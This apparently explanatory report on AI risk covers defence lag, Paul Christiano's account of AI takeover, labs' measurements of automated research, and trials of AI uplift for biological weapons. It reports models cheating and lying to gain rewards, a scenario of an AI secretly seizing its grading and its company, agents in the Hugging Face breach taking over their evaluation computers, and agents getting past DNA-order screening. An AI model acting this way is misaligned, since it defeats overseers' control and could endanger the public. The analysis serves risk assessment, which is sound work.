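We can use the Epoch Capabilities Index to measure how far defences lag behind AI. As an illustration, not a forecast, suppose the best AI gains 15 points a year and a defence takes 12 months to put in place. When the defence is ready, the best AI will be 15 points ahead of the systems that prompted the defence, roughly the gap between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4.8.

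Now suppose AI progress runs four times faster, at 60 points a year, while the defenders work 1.5 times faster and need eight months. In eight months AI gains 40 points. In general,

lag = 15 points × (speed-up of AI progress ÷ speed-up of defence)

| AI progress | Defence | Time the defence takes | Lag in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Current speed | Current speed | 12 months | 15 |
| 1.9 times faster | Current speed | 12 months | 28.5 |
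| 1.9 times faster | 1.5 times faster | 8 months | 19 |
| 4 times faster | 1.5 times faster | 8 months | 40 |
| 4 times faster | 4 times faster | 3 months | 15 |

The lag depends on the ratio of the two speeds, so fast AI progress does not increase it if the defence speeds up equally.

METR found that Anthropic's models had improved about 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they had before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8), according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. A fourfold speed-up would therefore be well beyond what METR measured. The comparison is also rough, because METR used Anthropic's own version of the index. For the field as a whole, Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated?* finds strong evidence that progress has sped up but cannot determine a precise rate.

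A bigger limitation is that the index measures general ability, not danger. A model that gains forty points might have passed a dangerous threshold, or it might mostly have improved at mathematics. Some defences also remain effective as AI improves. For example, an operator's ability to run a pump by hand is just as useful against an attacker who has next year's AI.

### Can defenders keep up?

The timing argument holds only if the threat speeds up more than the defence, and there are good reasons to doubt that it always does.

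Attackers also have to do slow physical work. If AI supplies dangerous knowledge four times sooner but the laboratory work takes as long as before, the attack does not come four times sooner. Chan and colleagues point out, however, that once a virus is released it copies itself and spreads without further effort, whereas somebody has to manufacture a vaccine, distribute it and give it to people one at a time. The vaccine also needs a regulator's approval, unlike the attack. Slow physical work therefore protects people before a release and mostly hurts them afterwards, which is a strong reason to prepare vaccines, protective equipment and factories in advance.

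Defenders are better placed in cybersecurity, because they can use the same AI as attackers to look for weaknesses. Ben Garfinkel and Allan Dafoe, whose 2019 work Chan and colleagues cite, argued that growing investment on both sides can favour attackers at first and defenders later. As a toy example, suppose a program has 100 weaknesses, an attacker and a defender each find a random share of them, and the defender fixes everything it finds. If each finds 10%, the attacker is left with about 9 weaknesses that the defender missed. If each finds 50%, the attacker is left with about 25. At 90% the number falls back to about 9, and at 99% to about 1.

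The toy example assumes that the defender fixes everything it finds, which may not hold in practice. Chan and colleagues expect attack and defence to keep pace in largely digital fields, but they add in a note that human organisations could slow the defenders. A large software company can often patch its own servers within hours, but a small water utility may have to wait for its supplier, test the patch and find a time when it can stop the equipment. Many organisations that run essential services are like this, so AI could make the internet as a whole safer while leaving essential services more exposed. New software also brings new weaknesses, which could keep the program in the toy example from ever reaching 99%.

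Defenders can gain time if they get access to a new model before attackers do. In the illustration, the defence took eight months and AI gained five points a month, so a four-month head start would halve the lag from 40 points to 20. Chan and colleagues cite a May 2026 estimate that open models trail the best closed ones by four months, which makes that a realistic figure to try. But the head start disappears if somebody steals the model, and it's useless if the defenders are not ready to start work.

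None of this helps as much with loss of control. AI can speed up safety research, but defenders would be relying on the kind of system they are trying to check. According to Chan and colleagues, nobody has yet worked out how to use AI reliably for oversight, and recent generations of systems have become harder to oversee. Unlike a virus, an AI agent could eventually understand the defences against it and plan around them. The UN panel leaves open whether today's safeguards will still work once agents can do this.

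The timing argument is therefore strongest for pandemics once a pathogen has been released, and for AI oversight. It is weaker for software that its makers can patch quickly, and for the early stages of a biological attack.

### Christiano's account of a takeover

In November 2026 Christiano gave three public lectures in Toronto on how AI could take control from people. He is an influential critic of the current pace of AI development because he co-invented reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains models on people's judgements of their answers, and sits on the board of the OpenAI Foundation, though he was speaking for himself. He defines a takeover as AI systems pursuing their own goals and controlling what happens on Earth as people do now, while anyone trying to stop them would be as powerless as a private citizen against the US military. He thinks the chance of this is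 roughly 50% if companies build AI as fast and as easily as they can, though he has no quantitative model to support that number.

In October 2026, AI made a burst of advances in mathematics that he says surpassed the previous decade's, and he asks what would happen if machine learning research advanced as quickly. According to BetaKit's *AI development unlikely to slow anytime soon, OpenAI Foundation board member says* (2026), he grants that machine learning is messier than mathematics and depends more on computing power. But it also gets more money and attention. Within four years, he says, there could be billions of AI systems that outperform the best people at everything and think much faster.

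He then explains why such systems might turn against people. Training produces models that seek high scores, and increasingly they cheat and lie to get them. When developers penalise the cheating, the models sometimes learn to cheat more cleverly. For a hard enough task, the surest way to a high score may be to seize control of the grading. *On Dwarkesh Patel's November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano* (thezvi, 2026) describes what might happen next. The company training the AI would object if it noticed, so the AI might secretly compromise the whole company, then extend its control further to protect what it already had. In this account, the AI takes over to keep control of the grading and protect its score, rather than from an original desire to rule.

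In the Hugging Face breach, OpenAI's agents took over the computers running their own evaluation. According to an introduction to the lectures, this followed almost the same course as a takeover attempt would. The main differences were that the agents did not treat people as obstacles and had no ambition to take over fully.

Christiano expects a future AI to have advantages in hacking, politics and persuasion, drones and robots, and new weapons. Even if people were physically able to switch it off, getting enough of them to agree could be difficult. Companies and countries would fear falling behind rivals that kept their systems running, and the AI could interfere with efforts to coordinate. He told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (2026), in *Paul Christiano*, that he also worries about theft. If a laboratory delayed a dangerous system, somebody might steal it, and slowing down would then have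 far greater drawbacks.

Sceptics answer that this scenario depends on aims and abilities that nobody has observed. Juan Andrés Guerrero-Saade, a security researcher who sits on an OpenAI advisory council, told the Associated Press that doomsday arguments "don't really hold water" and help laboratories to recruit. They may help with recruitment, but that doesn't show which step in the argument is wrong. The recruitment point also fits Christiano poorly, since he wants the laboratories to slow down.

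A better objection is that an agent that cheats on a test is seeking a score, which is a very different aim from controlling a government. thezvi lists several points at which the scenario could end well. The AI could get its reward and not care about keeping control. It could decide against the plan because of the risks or the consequences. People could notice while the problem was still easy to fix. thezvi also expects many readers to disagree with Christiano's claim that such an incident could escalate. Their disagreement would be reasonable, because the Hugging Face breach is evidence that agents will break out of a test, but not that they would go on to entrench themselves against people.

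The abilities are also in doubt. The podcaster Patel, in *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (2026), agrees with sceptics that current models lack basic learning abilities, which makes them less useful at work, though he expects superintelligence by 2030. METR concluded that AI cannot yet make the most important contributions to training models on its own, according to a summary by the Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). Some of the means Christiano describes also depend on physical things, such as enough robots to be worth hijacking. But persuasion and hacking need no robots, and Christiano's argument concerns the systems that automated research might produce, not current ones.

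It is hard to judge future systems by present ones. In Patel's *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (2026), Ege Erdil and Daniel Kokotajlo disagree about how well a much larger and more capable population of AIs would treat people, and about how much it matters that today's systems mostly seem nice. Good behaviour today is some evidence that future systems will behave well, but it comes from systems that people can still correct, and an AI that needs human approval has a reason to behave well whatever its aims. If Christiano's argument is right, there should be signs well before a takeover, such as agents hiding copies of themselves outside the company or resisting attempts to remove them from its computers. If agents become much more capable under weak supervision and still show no such signs, his argument will look less likely.

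## Laboratories' own measurements of automated AI research

In 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI published detailed figures on their use of AI in their own research. Some of these figures measure AI's share of the work, some measure its speed on a particular task, and a few measure how fast the models improve, but people often quote them as if they all measured the same thing.

Suppose a hypothetical project needs six days of coding, one day of deciding what to do and three days of waiting for experiments to run. If AI does all the coding in half a day, it has taken over 86% of the human work (six of seven days) and codes twelve times as fast as people did. But the project still takes four and a half days instead of ten, so it goes only about 2.2 times as fast. The gain is even smaller if every team speeds up like this and they all queue for the same chips. Finishing projects sooner also improves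 the next model only if the projects produce useful results.

### AI's share of the work

Anthropic introduced its R&D Automation Index in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, alongside figures on oversight and computing power. The index uses Epoch AI's scale, which runs from AL0, where AI plays no part, to AL5, where no human is involved. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* describes the upper levels. At AL3, AI can do large parts of a task under close human direction. At AL4, which Anthropic calls "leads", AI can do most of a task from a high-level prompt while a person supervises. At AL5, AI would find a problem, decide what work was needed, and develop, test and deploy a solution. Anthropic drew on internal work records, including Slack messages, and had its own models rate the work.

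By this measure, Claude led 26% of Anthropic's AI research and development in August 2026, up from less than 1% in February. More than 90% of the work was at AL3 or above, and none of the work Anthropic measured was at AL5.

The share of tasks above a cut-off can rise dramatically, as it did here, when the underlying ability has improved only a little. If many tasks were just short of AL4 in February, a modestly better model could have brought them all up to AL4 within months. Using Claude as the rater is another weakness. A generous rater would inflate the figures for both months, so the rise is probably more reliable than either figure, provided the rater and the records stayed comparable. Outsiders can't repeat the exercise because the records are private.

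Anthropic measures the share of code lines merged into production (added to the software it runs) that it can attribute to Claude. That share was over 80% in May 2026, up from low single digits before the company released its coding agent, Claude Code, in February 2025. The company's leaders have estimated 90% or more, but their estimates include scripts and experimental code. Anthropic says the 80% figure is conservative because its tracking misses some of Claude's code and automatic generators wrote some of the code not attributed to Claude.

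The typical engineer also merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. Anthropic says this almost certainly overstates the productivity gain, and Amdahl's law supports that. If every project needs a fixed amount of code, faster coding could multiply an engineer's output by eight only if she had spent at least seven-eighths of her time coding. More likely, people now use much more code per project because it takes so little effort to produce, and the extra code is worth less than the code they used to write by hand. A version of this argument appears in the discussion of a post by Thomas Kwa of METR, who modelled how code output relates to research output. He presents the model as his own opinion and says that others at METR disagree.

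One of Anthropic's examples is work of this kind. In April 2026, Claude made over 800 fixes that reduced one class of errors by a factor of a thousand. The engineer in charge estimated that a person would have needed four years to do the same. The fixes were useful, but Anthropic says the work wouldn't have been done without Claude. It therefore increased Claude's share of the work but didn't save four years of human labor.

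OpenAI instead adds up how long its agents run, converts the total into eight-hour workdays and compares it with human labour. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that by mid-August 2026 the company's research organisation was using 3.1 agent-workdays for every human workday, so agents accounted for about three-quarters of all hours worked. Before June, the agents' total had been lower than the humans'. This measure can overstate the agents' contribution, because an agent can run for hours without making progress and it is easy to run ten at once.

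OpenAI also sorted its agents' output by type of work and found that high-level planning still made up a very small fraction of it. This suggests that people still make most of the big decisions, but the measure is crude because it counts tokens, the small pieces of text that models produce, and an important decision may take very few of them.

### Performance on research tasks

Every time Anthropic releases a model, it gives the model code that trains a small AI system and asks it to make the code run as fast as possible while passing the same correctness checks. The model rewrites the code, runs it, times it and tries again. In May 2025 Claude Opus 4 averaged a speed-up of about 3 times. By April 2026 Claude Mythos Preview reached about 52 times. A skilled researcher needs four to eight hours to achieve a speed-up of 4 times.

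Anthropic warns against reading the figure of 52 as a speed-up of real training, because it depends heavily on how much room for improvement the starting code leaves. Engineers have presumably already removed much of the waste from the code that trains frontier models. Comparing models on the same task is more informative. In eleven months, Claude went from slightly worse than what a researcher achieves in a day to far better.

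This task has a fixed goal. It is harder to test how well a model chooses what to try. Anthropic found 129 moments in real sessions where a researcher had taken an unhelpful detour. It showed various models the work up to that point and asked what they would do next. Another Claude, which could see how the session had turned out, judged whether the model or the researcher had suggested the better step. It preferred Claude Opus 4.5's suggestion 51% of the time and Mythos Preview's 64% of the time. Anthropic had picked moments when the researcher chose badly, so these rates are not evidence of superhuman judgement. At 127 other moments, when the researcher had chosen well, the judge preferred the models' suggestions only about 20% of the time.

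Anthropic has also had Claude agents work on the open research problem of whether a weaker model can reliably supervise a stronger one. Results were scored on a scale where 0% is the weak supervisor's own performance and 100% is the strong model's performance when trained on correct answers. Two researchers reached about 23% in roughly a week. The agents reached 97% in 800 cumulative hours, using about $18,000 of computing power. They designed every experiment, but people had chosen the problem and written the scoring rules. The result also did not transfer cleanly to full-scale models. Agents are best at persistent search against a fixed score, which can produce methods that work only on the test.

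On 6 September 2026 OpenAI announced that it had achieved its goal of an "automated research intern", which it defines as a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. To measure agents' performance, OpenAI used an AI classifier to estimate how long the tasks its researchers gave them would have taken a person and to judge whether the agents succeeded. It excluded cases with an uncertain outcome. Success rates generally rose between January and July, but in over half of the successful tasks estimated to take a person four to eight hours, a human had intervened at least once.

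This is consistent with the claim, since the definition includes human direction and human interns need help too. But OpenAI says agents need more steering as tasks get more complex, and four to eight hours is at most one working day. Agents probably need help more often on tasks that take several days.

The technology writer Ramez Naam, in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* (2026), interprets OpenAI's data on real research tasks as showing no upward trend. OpenAI's rising success rates do not disprove this, because researchers learn which tasks are worth giving to an agent, and the success rate on the tasks they choose can therefore rise even if the agents have not improved.

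### Has AI doubled the pace of progress?

Anthropic's safety policy has a threshold for "dramatic acceleration" of AI research, and the company tests for a sustained doubling of the pace of progress caused by AI. In the system card for Claude Opus 5.5, the technical report released with the model in September 2026, Anthropic reported finding no such doubling. The card estimated a speed-up of at least 1.5 times, according to thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*.

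Anthropic measures the pace of AI progress in points gained per year on its own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. A page of online notes titled *Epoch AI* explains that the index uses item response theory, a method also used for school exams. It estimates the difficulty of the tests and the ability of the models together, which puts models that took different tests on one scale. Anthropic's version covers about 300 models and hundreds of tests, most of them internal, so its scores are not directly comparable with the public ones.

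METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published on 5 November 2026, is the best evidence so far. METR spent about 11 weeks examining internal data and interviewing staff. It concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though the figure could be anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times, as Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports. METR is confident that faster growth in training compute does not explain the change. It attributes about 80% of the acceleration to AI, but considers that figure very uncertain.

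METR's figure of 1.9 from the index means an increase of 0.9 over the old pace. Attributing 80% of that increase, or 0.72, to AI would give a speed-up of about 1.7 times, which is less than a doubling. The same calculation gives about 1.2 at the bottom of METR's wider range and 2.6 at the top. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, thinks Anthropic appears to have crossed its threshold already, judging from the report and the company's policy. The data are consistent with both her reading and the system card's, and a year is a short time for judging whether a speed-up is sustained.

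Some of the difference comes from which models each estimate includes. The system card for Claude Haiku 5.5 gave a speed-up of 1.7 times, and METR got a higher figure because it added unreleased models. Three of those models finished training between July and October, according to The Indian Express. As thezvi points out, someone looking only at public models could argue that progress jumped once, at Mythos Preview, and otherwise kept its old pace. The public can therefore see an acceleration only when the companies release the models.

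The index could overstate or understate the pace of AI progress. It measures tasks that are easy to check, where AI may be improving fastest. Infobae also reports METR's caution that growth from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would make the recent pace look more impressive than it is. But the estimate could prove too low if automating more research tasks speeds up progress further.

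Anthropic's employees report much larger individual gains. In informal Slack polls in October, those using the company's most capable internal model said they were on average about 12 times as productive as without AI, twice what they had reported a few months earlier with Claude Mythos 5. METR considers the polls very weak evidence because people answered with little effort and an individual's speed-up is different from the company's. Even if the answers were right, a twelvefold gain for individuals would have come with only about a twofold gain in the pace of progress.

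METR saw no sign of a major bottleneck in algorithms, computing power or data over the next 12 months. It is not confident about this because its view of the possible bottlenecks changed several times during the assessment. A doubled pace also doesn't show whether progress will keep accelerating, which depends on r and on how much research needs more chips.

### Who can check the figures?

METR had unusually good access, but Anthropic had the right to remove non-public information from METR's report and removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Much of that evidence had several plausible interpretations, so the public has to trust METR's judgement as well as its honesty.

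Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish accepts that the redactions make the work harder to check. He defends them by saying that the details are commercially sensitive and would show other developers how to go faster, ETV Bharat reports. He has a point, though the company also benefits from the secrecy. If the details really are dangerous to publish, the best substitute for publication is to let several independent groups see them and report whether they agree. Anthropic says it plans to embed evaluators from multiple organisations.

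METR is funded by donations and takes no payment from AI companies, although they give it access to models and free use of them, according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*. In a May review of Anthropic's February risk report, METR (2026) said the report did not adequately support its conclusion. It thought that the staff survey provided little evidence, partly because of its sample size and framing, and that Anthropic had overlooked how much AI could speed up research before automating it fully. In November, METR said that Anthropic's public risk report from August "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring".

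*When AI Builds AI* (Toner, Beers and colleagues, January 2026) described how outsiders depended almost entirely on what companies chose to release. METR's assessment is an improvement, but it covers only Anthropic. OpenAI's figures come from its own logs and classifier, though OpenAI says the law should require companies to track their progress publicly.

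## Experiments on AI help with biological weapons

No ethical experiment could show directly whether AI helps someone start a pandemic, so researchers test parts of the task. They give models exam questions about virology, ask volunteers to plan an attack on paper, or have beginners work with harmless organisms in a laboratory. Developers use the results to decide whether a model has passed a capability threshold, a level of dangerous ability at which their own policy requires stronger safeguards.

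| Evidence | Step towards a pandemic that it tests | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Knowledge test | Knowing what to do, and why an experiment failed | Whether a novice could get and use the answer; all physical work |
| Planning exercise | Turning knowledge into a plan, including how to obtain materials | Carrying out the plan |
| Laboratory trial with harmless stand-ins | Laboratory skill | Obtaining materials, production in quantity, release |
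| Developer's threshold decision | None directly, since it is a judgement about the whole chain | Anything the underlying tests left out |

The results are less alarming the closer the experiments are to real laboratory work. Models answer virology questions better than most experts and make novices several times more accurate on computer-based tasks, but they made little measurable difference in the one large laboratory trial.

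### Knowledge tests

Götting and colleagues introduced the best-known test, the Virology Capabilities Test, in 2025. Virology experts wrote and reviewed its questions, which cover laboratory methods and troubleshooting experiments. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), which describes tests on a model called Beam, states that the questions leave out explicitly hazardous material and that a score measures relevant knowledge rather than the ability to carry out an attack.

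OpenAI's o3 model outperformed 94% of virology experts on questions in their own specialities, according to a post from METR (2026). This was striking because people usually learn troubleshooting from years of practice. The models still make many mistakes. Claude Mythos Preview scored 0.57 out of 1, according to *Section 2*, a page of online notes on Anthropic's system card for the model. Scores from different reports may not be comparable because some testers use only the questions without images, as in the Beam results, which cover 107 of 279 questions.

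Some tests have also become too easy. *Interpreting Dual-Use Biology Benchmarks for Frontier AI* (Ellison, Lee and colleagues, 2026) found that many tasks in biology benchmarks are no longer very informative about new models. Recent gains were concentrated in difficult tasks, which researchers also think matter most for real-world risk. An average over all the tasks could therefore hide this progress.

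Testing a model alone doesn't show how well people can use it, since they may ask the wrong question or miss a wrong answer. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) therefore tested novices on eight sets of computer-based biology tasks. Some novices had only the internet, and others also had AI models. Those with models were 4.16 times as accurate, and on some tasks they beat experts. But *Novice Uplift?*, a critical blog post, gives the accuracy as about 5% without models and 17% with them, so most answers were still wrong. The models often did better alone than novices did with their help, which suggests that the novices were not making full use of them.

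Agents can do some of this work with much less help from a person. *ABC-Bench* (Liu, Nedungadi and colleagues, 2026) tested them on three tasks that need both biology and programming: writing code for a laboratory robot, designing pieces of DNA, and getting past the checks that suppliers run on DNA orders. Every agent tested beat the median expert on all three. In three follow-up experiments, a robot ran code written by OpenAI's o4-mini-high and assembled the intended DNA. A user with access to such a robot would need less manual skill.

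### Planning exercises

Early planning exercises found no significant uplift, meaning that people with AI did not do clearly better than people without it. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026) lists two from 2024: a randomised exercise in which 15 teams played attackers, and an Anthropic trial with 30 experts and Claude 3 models. Models have improved so much since then that these results are now mainly of historical interest.

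Future of Life Institute's *Human uplift trials* (2025) describes a 2025 Anthropic trial that tested how much Claude helps people plan to acquire biological weapons. Groups of eight to ten people had up to two days to write a comprehensive plan. The control group had only basic internet resources, while the others could also use Claude with its safeguards removed. The consulting firm Deloitte graded the plans against a detailed rubric covering the key steps. People using Claude Opus 4 scored 2.53 times as high as the control group, and people using the smaller Claude Sonnet 4 scored 1.70 times as high.

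With so few people in each group, two or three unusually able participants could shift the average considerably. Anthropic still took the result seriously. Its *System card* (2025) explains that the company could not rule out dangerous uplift from Opus 4, so it released the model with stronger safeguards. Anthropic did not need proof that the model was dangerous to do this, since it could no longer show that the model was safe enough without those safeguards.

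Anthropic later ran a virology trial for Mythos Preview. According to the notes in *Section 2*, the control group scored 0.27 on average, while people using Mythos Preview as an agent scored 0.68. Participants using Mythos Preview still had an average of 4.3 critical failures, compared with 6.6 for those using the older Opus 4.6. One such failure might stop a real attempt, but an attacker with time could find and correct some of them.

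The ratio in this trial is about 2.5, almost the same as for Opus 4 a year earlier. The two trials used different tasks, so the similar ratios don't show that the models had stopped improving. The control group's score also limits how high the ratio can go. If the control group scores 0.27, even a perfect score is only 3.7 times as high. The number of critical failures, which was falling, is more useful for judging whether a plan might work.

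### The randomised laboratory trial

Most of these studies don't include laboratory work. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest public randomised trial of whether AI helps novices with this kind of laboratory work.

Between June and August 2025, 153 people came to a laboratory in Massachusetts for up to 39 four-hour sessions. Most were undergraduates, and none had more than two weeks of experience with the main techniques. Everyone first received four hours of training in using AI. Hong and colleagues then randomly assigned 77 of them to use the internet and the latest models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. The other 76 had the internet with AI tools blocked. The models ran without safety classifiers, the filters that detect and block dangerous requests.

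Nobody taught the participants laboratory methods. They received a goal for each of five tasks and a list of available materials, some of them irrelevant, and had to work out the rest. Together the tasks resembled the process of making a virus from a known genetic sequence, but they used a harmless virus. The people who assessed the samples did not know which group had produced them.

Before the trial, Hong and colleagues chose completion of all three core tasks as their main measure, or primary endpoint. The tasks were growing cells, assembling DNA and producing the virus. Four of the 77 people with AI (5.2%) and five of the 76 without it (6.6%) completed all three, so the researchers detected no benefit from AI on this measure.

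This result is too uncertain to show that AI does not help. If two more people in the AI group had finished, that group would have had the higher success rate. The 95% confidence interval for the ratio of success rates runs from 0.24 to 2.62, so the data are compatible with AI cutting the success rate to about a quarter or raising it more than two and a half times.

The trial had little chance of detecting a moderate benefit because the tasks were harder than expected. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of 18.8% without AI and 40.4% with it. Experts and skilled forecasters had predicted 12% and 27%. With so few successes, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. Even if AI had tripled the odds, the trial would have missed the effect about a quarter of the time.

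Hong and colleagues combined all five tasks in a statistical model, which estimates that AI makes success at a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% credible interval from 0.74 to 2.62. The model gives about an 85% probability that the effect is positive. Hong and colleagues chose this analysis after seeing how few people had finished, so it deserves less weight than one planned in advance. It is still the best estimate of how these AI models affected novices' success, and it makes a very large effect unlikely.

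Small gains on individual tasks could compound over a long process. If AI made each of three independent tasks 1.4 times as likely to succeed, completing all three would be about 2.7 times as likely. But the trial does not support an effect that large. For the core sequence, the same model estimates a ratio of only 1.32, again with a wide interval.

Other results also suggest a modest benefit. In the cell-growing task, 68.8% of the AI group succeeded, compared with 55.3% of the internet group, and the AI group did so about six days sooner. Hong and colleagues also divided four of the tasks into 22 smaller steps. For 21 of these steps, more people completed the step in the AI group than in the internet group. This is weaker evidence than 22 independent comparisons would be, because a person who reaches a late step has usually completed the earlier ones.

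Two smaller laboratory studies had too few participants to add much evidence. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025) describes a pilot at Los Alamos National Laboratory in which ten employees with no laboratory experience tried a standard exercise with bacteria. Those with AI tended to do better. An eight-person trial by Anthropic found no evidence that AI helped.

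Zhang and colleagues' computer study used o3, Claude Opus 4 and other models from the same generation as those in the laboratory study. Better models alone therefore can't explain why the gain was fourfold at a computer but perhaps 1.4 times in the laboratory, and something about the laboratory made AI less useful.

### Bad advice or unskilled hands?

The obvious explanation is tacit knowledge, the know-how that people get from practice and find hard to put into words. Participants in both groups of the Hong trial rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model, perhaps because a video shows how to hold and move things. Over the weeks, people who used AI became less convinced that it was useful, while people without it became more convinced that it would have helped. If tacit knowledge was the main obstacle, better chatbots might not help much.

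*Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, published in November 2026 by Rodriguez, Mak, Admans and a colleague, points to another cause. The team, from RAND and the biosecurity organisation SecureBio, read the participants' laboratory notebooks and their conversations with the models. They focused on the DNA task, in which participants had to choose the right pieces at a computer before assembling them by hand.

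Rodriguez and colleagues found that only 29 people in the AI group had ended up with an approach that could have worked. Twelve of them succeeded, a rate of 41%. This is about twice the 21% calculated from the original coding, which counted 56 people as having requested the correct materials and made the failures look like a lack of laboratory skill. Many of the 56 had also requested wrong pieces and then used those.

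If the other 31 people who requested materials had received correct advice and also succeeded 41% of the time, about 13 more would have finished the task, for a total of 25 instead of 12. This rough estimate is probably too high, because the people who chose correctly may also have been better at the hands-on work. But it shows how much a purely computational mistake could have lowered the result.

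Rodriguez and colleagues found that 2026 models no longer make several of these mistakes and cope better with badly written questions. They conclude that a new trial could find more uplift. This inference is reasonable for the DNA task but weaker for tasks where advice was not the main problem. Replaying old questions to a new model also does not show whether a beginner would follow the better advice.

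Other SecureBio scientists doubt that inexperience was ever much protection. In *The Myth of the "Tacit Knowledge" Barrier* (2026), Jia, Bostock, Mak and four colleagues argue that the simplest path to biological misuse needs only foundational laboratory skills. The Hong trial partly supports their view, because more than half of the novices without AI learned to grow cells, which experts had expected to be difficult. But about 94% of all participants had not completed the three core tasks after eight weeks in a fully equipped laboratory, which counts against it. An attacker might have more time and motivation, but would also have to obtain a laboratory.

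### What Anthropic concluded about its 2026 models

Anthropic has two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. A model reaches CB-1 if it can significantly help people with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make or obtain and deploy known weapons that could cause catastrophic damage. CB-2 covers help with novel weapons, given to people who are more capable to begin with.

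According to *CB Threat Models*, another page of notes on Anthropic's Mythos Preview system card, the company thought the model had probably crossed the CB-1 threshold. The model could give specific, actionable information that saved even experts a lot of time, and it could combine knowledge from different fields. The CB-1 judgement was a cautious one based on knowledge tests, planning trials and expert opinion, because no laboratory trial had shown that novices could build a weapon with the model's help. Anthropic judged the remaining catastrophic risk, with its safeguards in place, to be "very low but not negligible".

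In its June 2026 system card for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, Anthropic again applied CB-1 and judged that the models had not crossed CB-2, though it called the CB-2 decision much less clear than for earlier models. It also wrote that Mythos 5 without safeguards "can significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors". In the same month, Anthropic judged, with some uncertainty, that the less capable Claude Sonnet 5 would give only limited uplift to people who could not otherwise develop such weapons.

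The June statement about Mythos 5 nearly says that the model had reached CB-2, which at the time covered models that could "significantly help" with novel weapons. The statement is consistent with the model falling short of CB-2 if it helps skilled teams with much of their work but not with the hardest parts of inventing a new weapon. Outsiders can't easily check where Anthropic drew that line.

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) changed the CB-2 threshold in August. Constantin (2026) reports in *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* that a model now meets the threshold if it can "functionally substitute" for the expertise involved. A model could help an expert team enormously without replacing any of its members, so a finding that a model is below CB-2 is less reassuring than it would have been before August. Anthropic then found that Claude Mythos 5.1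 was below the new threshold, relying heavily on the judgement of a few experts.

### AI-designed viruses

Novel weapons would require design as well as laboratory work, and AI has begun to design working viruses. Researchers at Stanford University and the Arc Institute used Evo 1 and Evo 2, models trained on genetic sequences much as a chatbot is trained on text, to design genomes for bacteriophages, which are viruses that infect bacteria. Hindustan Times' *Silicon meets DNA* describes the result as the first complete, functional genome made with the help of generative AI. According to TechRadar's *A human subject has been injected with an AI-designed virus* (2026), the models produced 700,000 candidates, the researchers made 285 of them, and 16 worked.

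In October 2026 Radical Numerics, a company founded by members of the Evo team, announced that a patient with a drug-resistant infection had received bacteriophages designed by its newer model. That model changes the part of an existing virus that attaches to bacteria, instead of writing a whole genome. The company has not published the results of the treatment.

The bacteriophage work is far from designing a human pathogen. Bacteriophages don't infect human cells, and researchers can safely test hundreds of designs on bacteria in a dish. A pandemic virus would have to infect human cells, survive the immune system and spread from person to person, and tests on cells in a dish can't show whether a design would do all of that. The work also depended on expert researchers with a good laboratory, so it is more relevant to what a well-funded team might eventually do than to what novices could.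 It still makes the general idea of AI-designed viral genomes more plausible.

### Newer models and skilled users

No published laboratory trial has tested how much 2026 models help novices. Citing the Hong trial as evidence that current chatbots are harmless therefore assumes that a year of progress made no difference to laboratory work. The newer knowledge scores are evidence of danger only if the gap between performance on computer tests and in the laboratory has mostly closed.

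The evidence gap is even bigger for skilled users, because the laboratory trials have studied novices. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review of the field, suggests that people with basic university training in biology may benefit more than novices, because they can ask more precise questions and judge the answers. GovAI's *Coding Agents Are Changing the Biosecurity Risk Landscape* argues that agents could let experts test and improve far more designs than before. But experts already know much of what a chatbot would explain, so their measured gain could be smaller than a novice's even if the resulting danger were greater.

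Anthropic says that older models such as Claude Opus 4 could not meaningfully help skilled users with dangerous biological research, but that newer ones can handle far more complex work, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic blocks weapons work queries on Claude AI from China, Russia users*. The company has also blocked working scientists whose research worried it. CBS News' *Anthropic says it disrupted scientists using Claude AI for possible biological weapons* reports that Anthropic regards these cases as evidence of what its models can do, but cannot show that the scientists intended harm. There was no comparison group, so it is also unclear how much the scientists could have done without Claude.

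State programmes are even harder to study. Anthropic cites a 2026 US intelligence assessment that several states probably maintain offensive biological and chemical weapons programmes. These programmes may already have the laboratories, staff and materials that novices lack, so the obstacles in the Hong trial would hardly apply to them. Researchers could recruit trained biologists for a trial with harmless organisms, but they could not reproduce a state's secret data or years of experience.

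Even a good trial can be out of date by the time it is published. The Hong trial was published nearly eight months after its first session. METR notes that such in-depth studies often do not fit into commercial release cycles. If AI research speeds up and laboratory trials do not, developers will have to base more of their threshold decisions on exams and planning exercises.

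## Simulated cyberattacks on networks and industrial systems

Cyberattacks are easier to study safely than biological attacks because researchers can let an AI system attack a network built for the purpose, called a cyber range. At the start of April 2026, no publicly released model had finished the UK government's best-known range. By December, two models were breaking into a much better protected range on every completed run.

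### How a cyber range works

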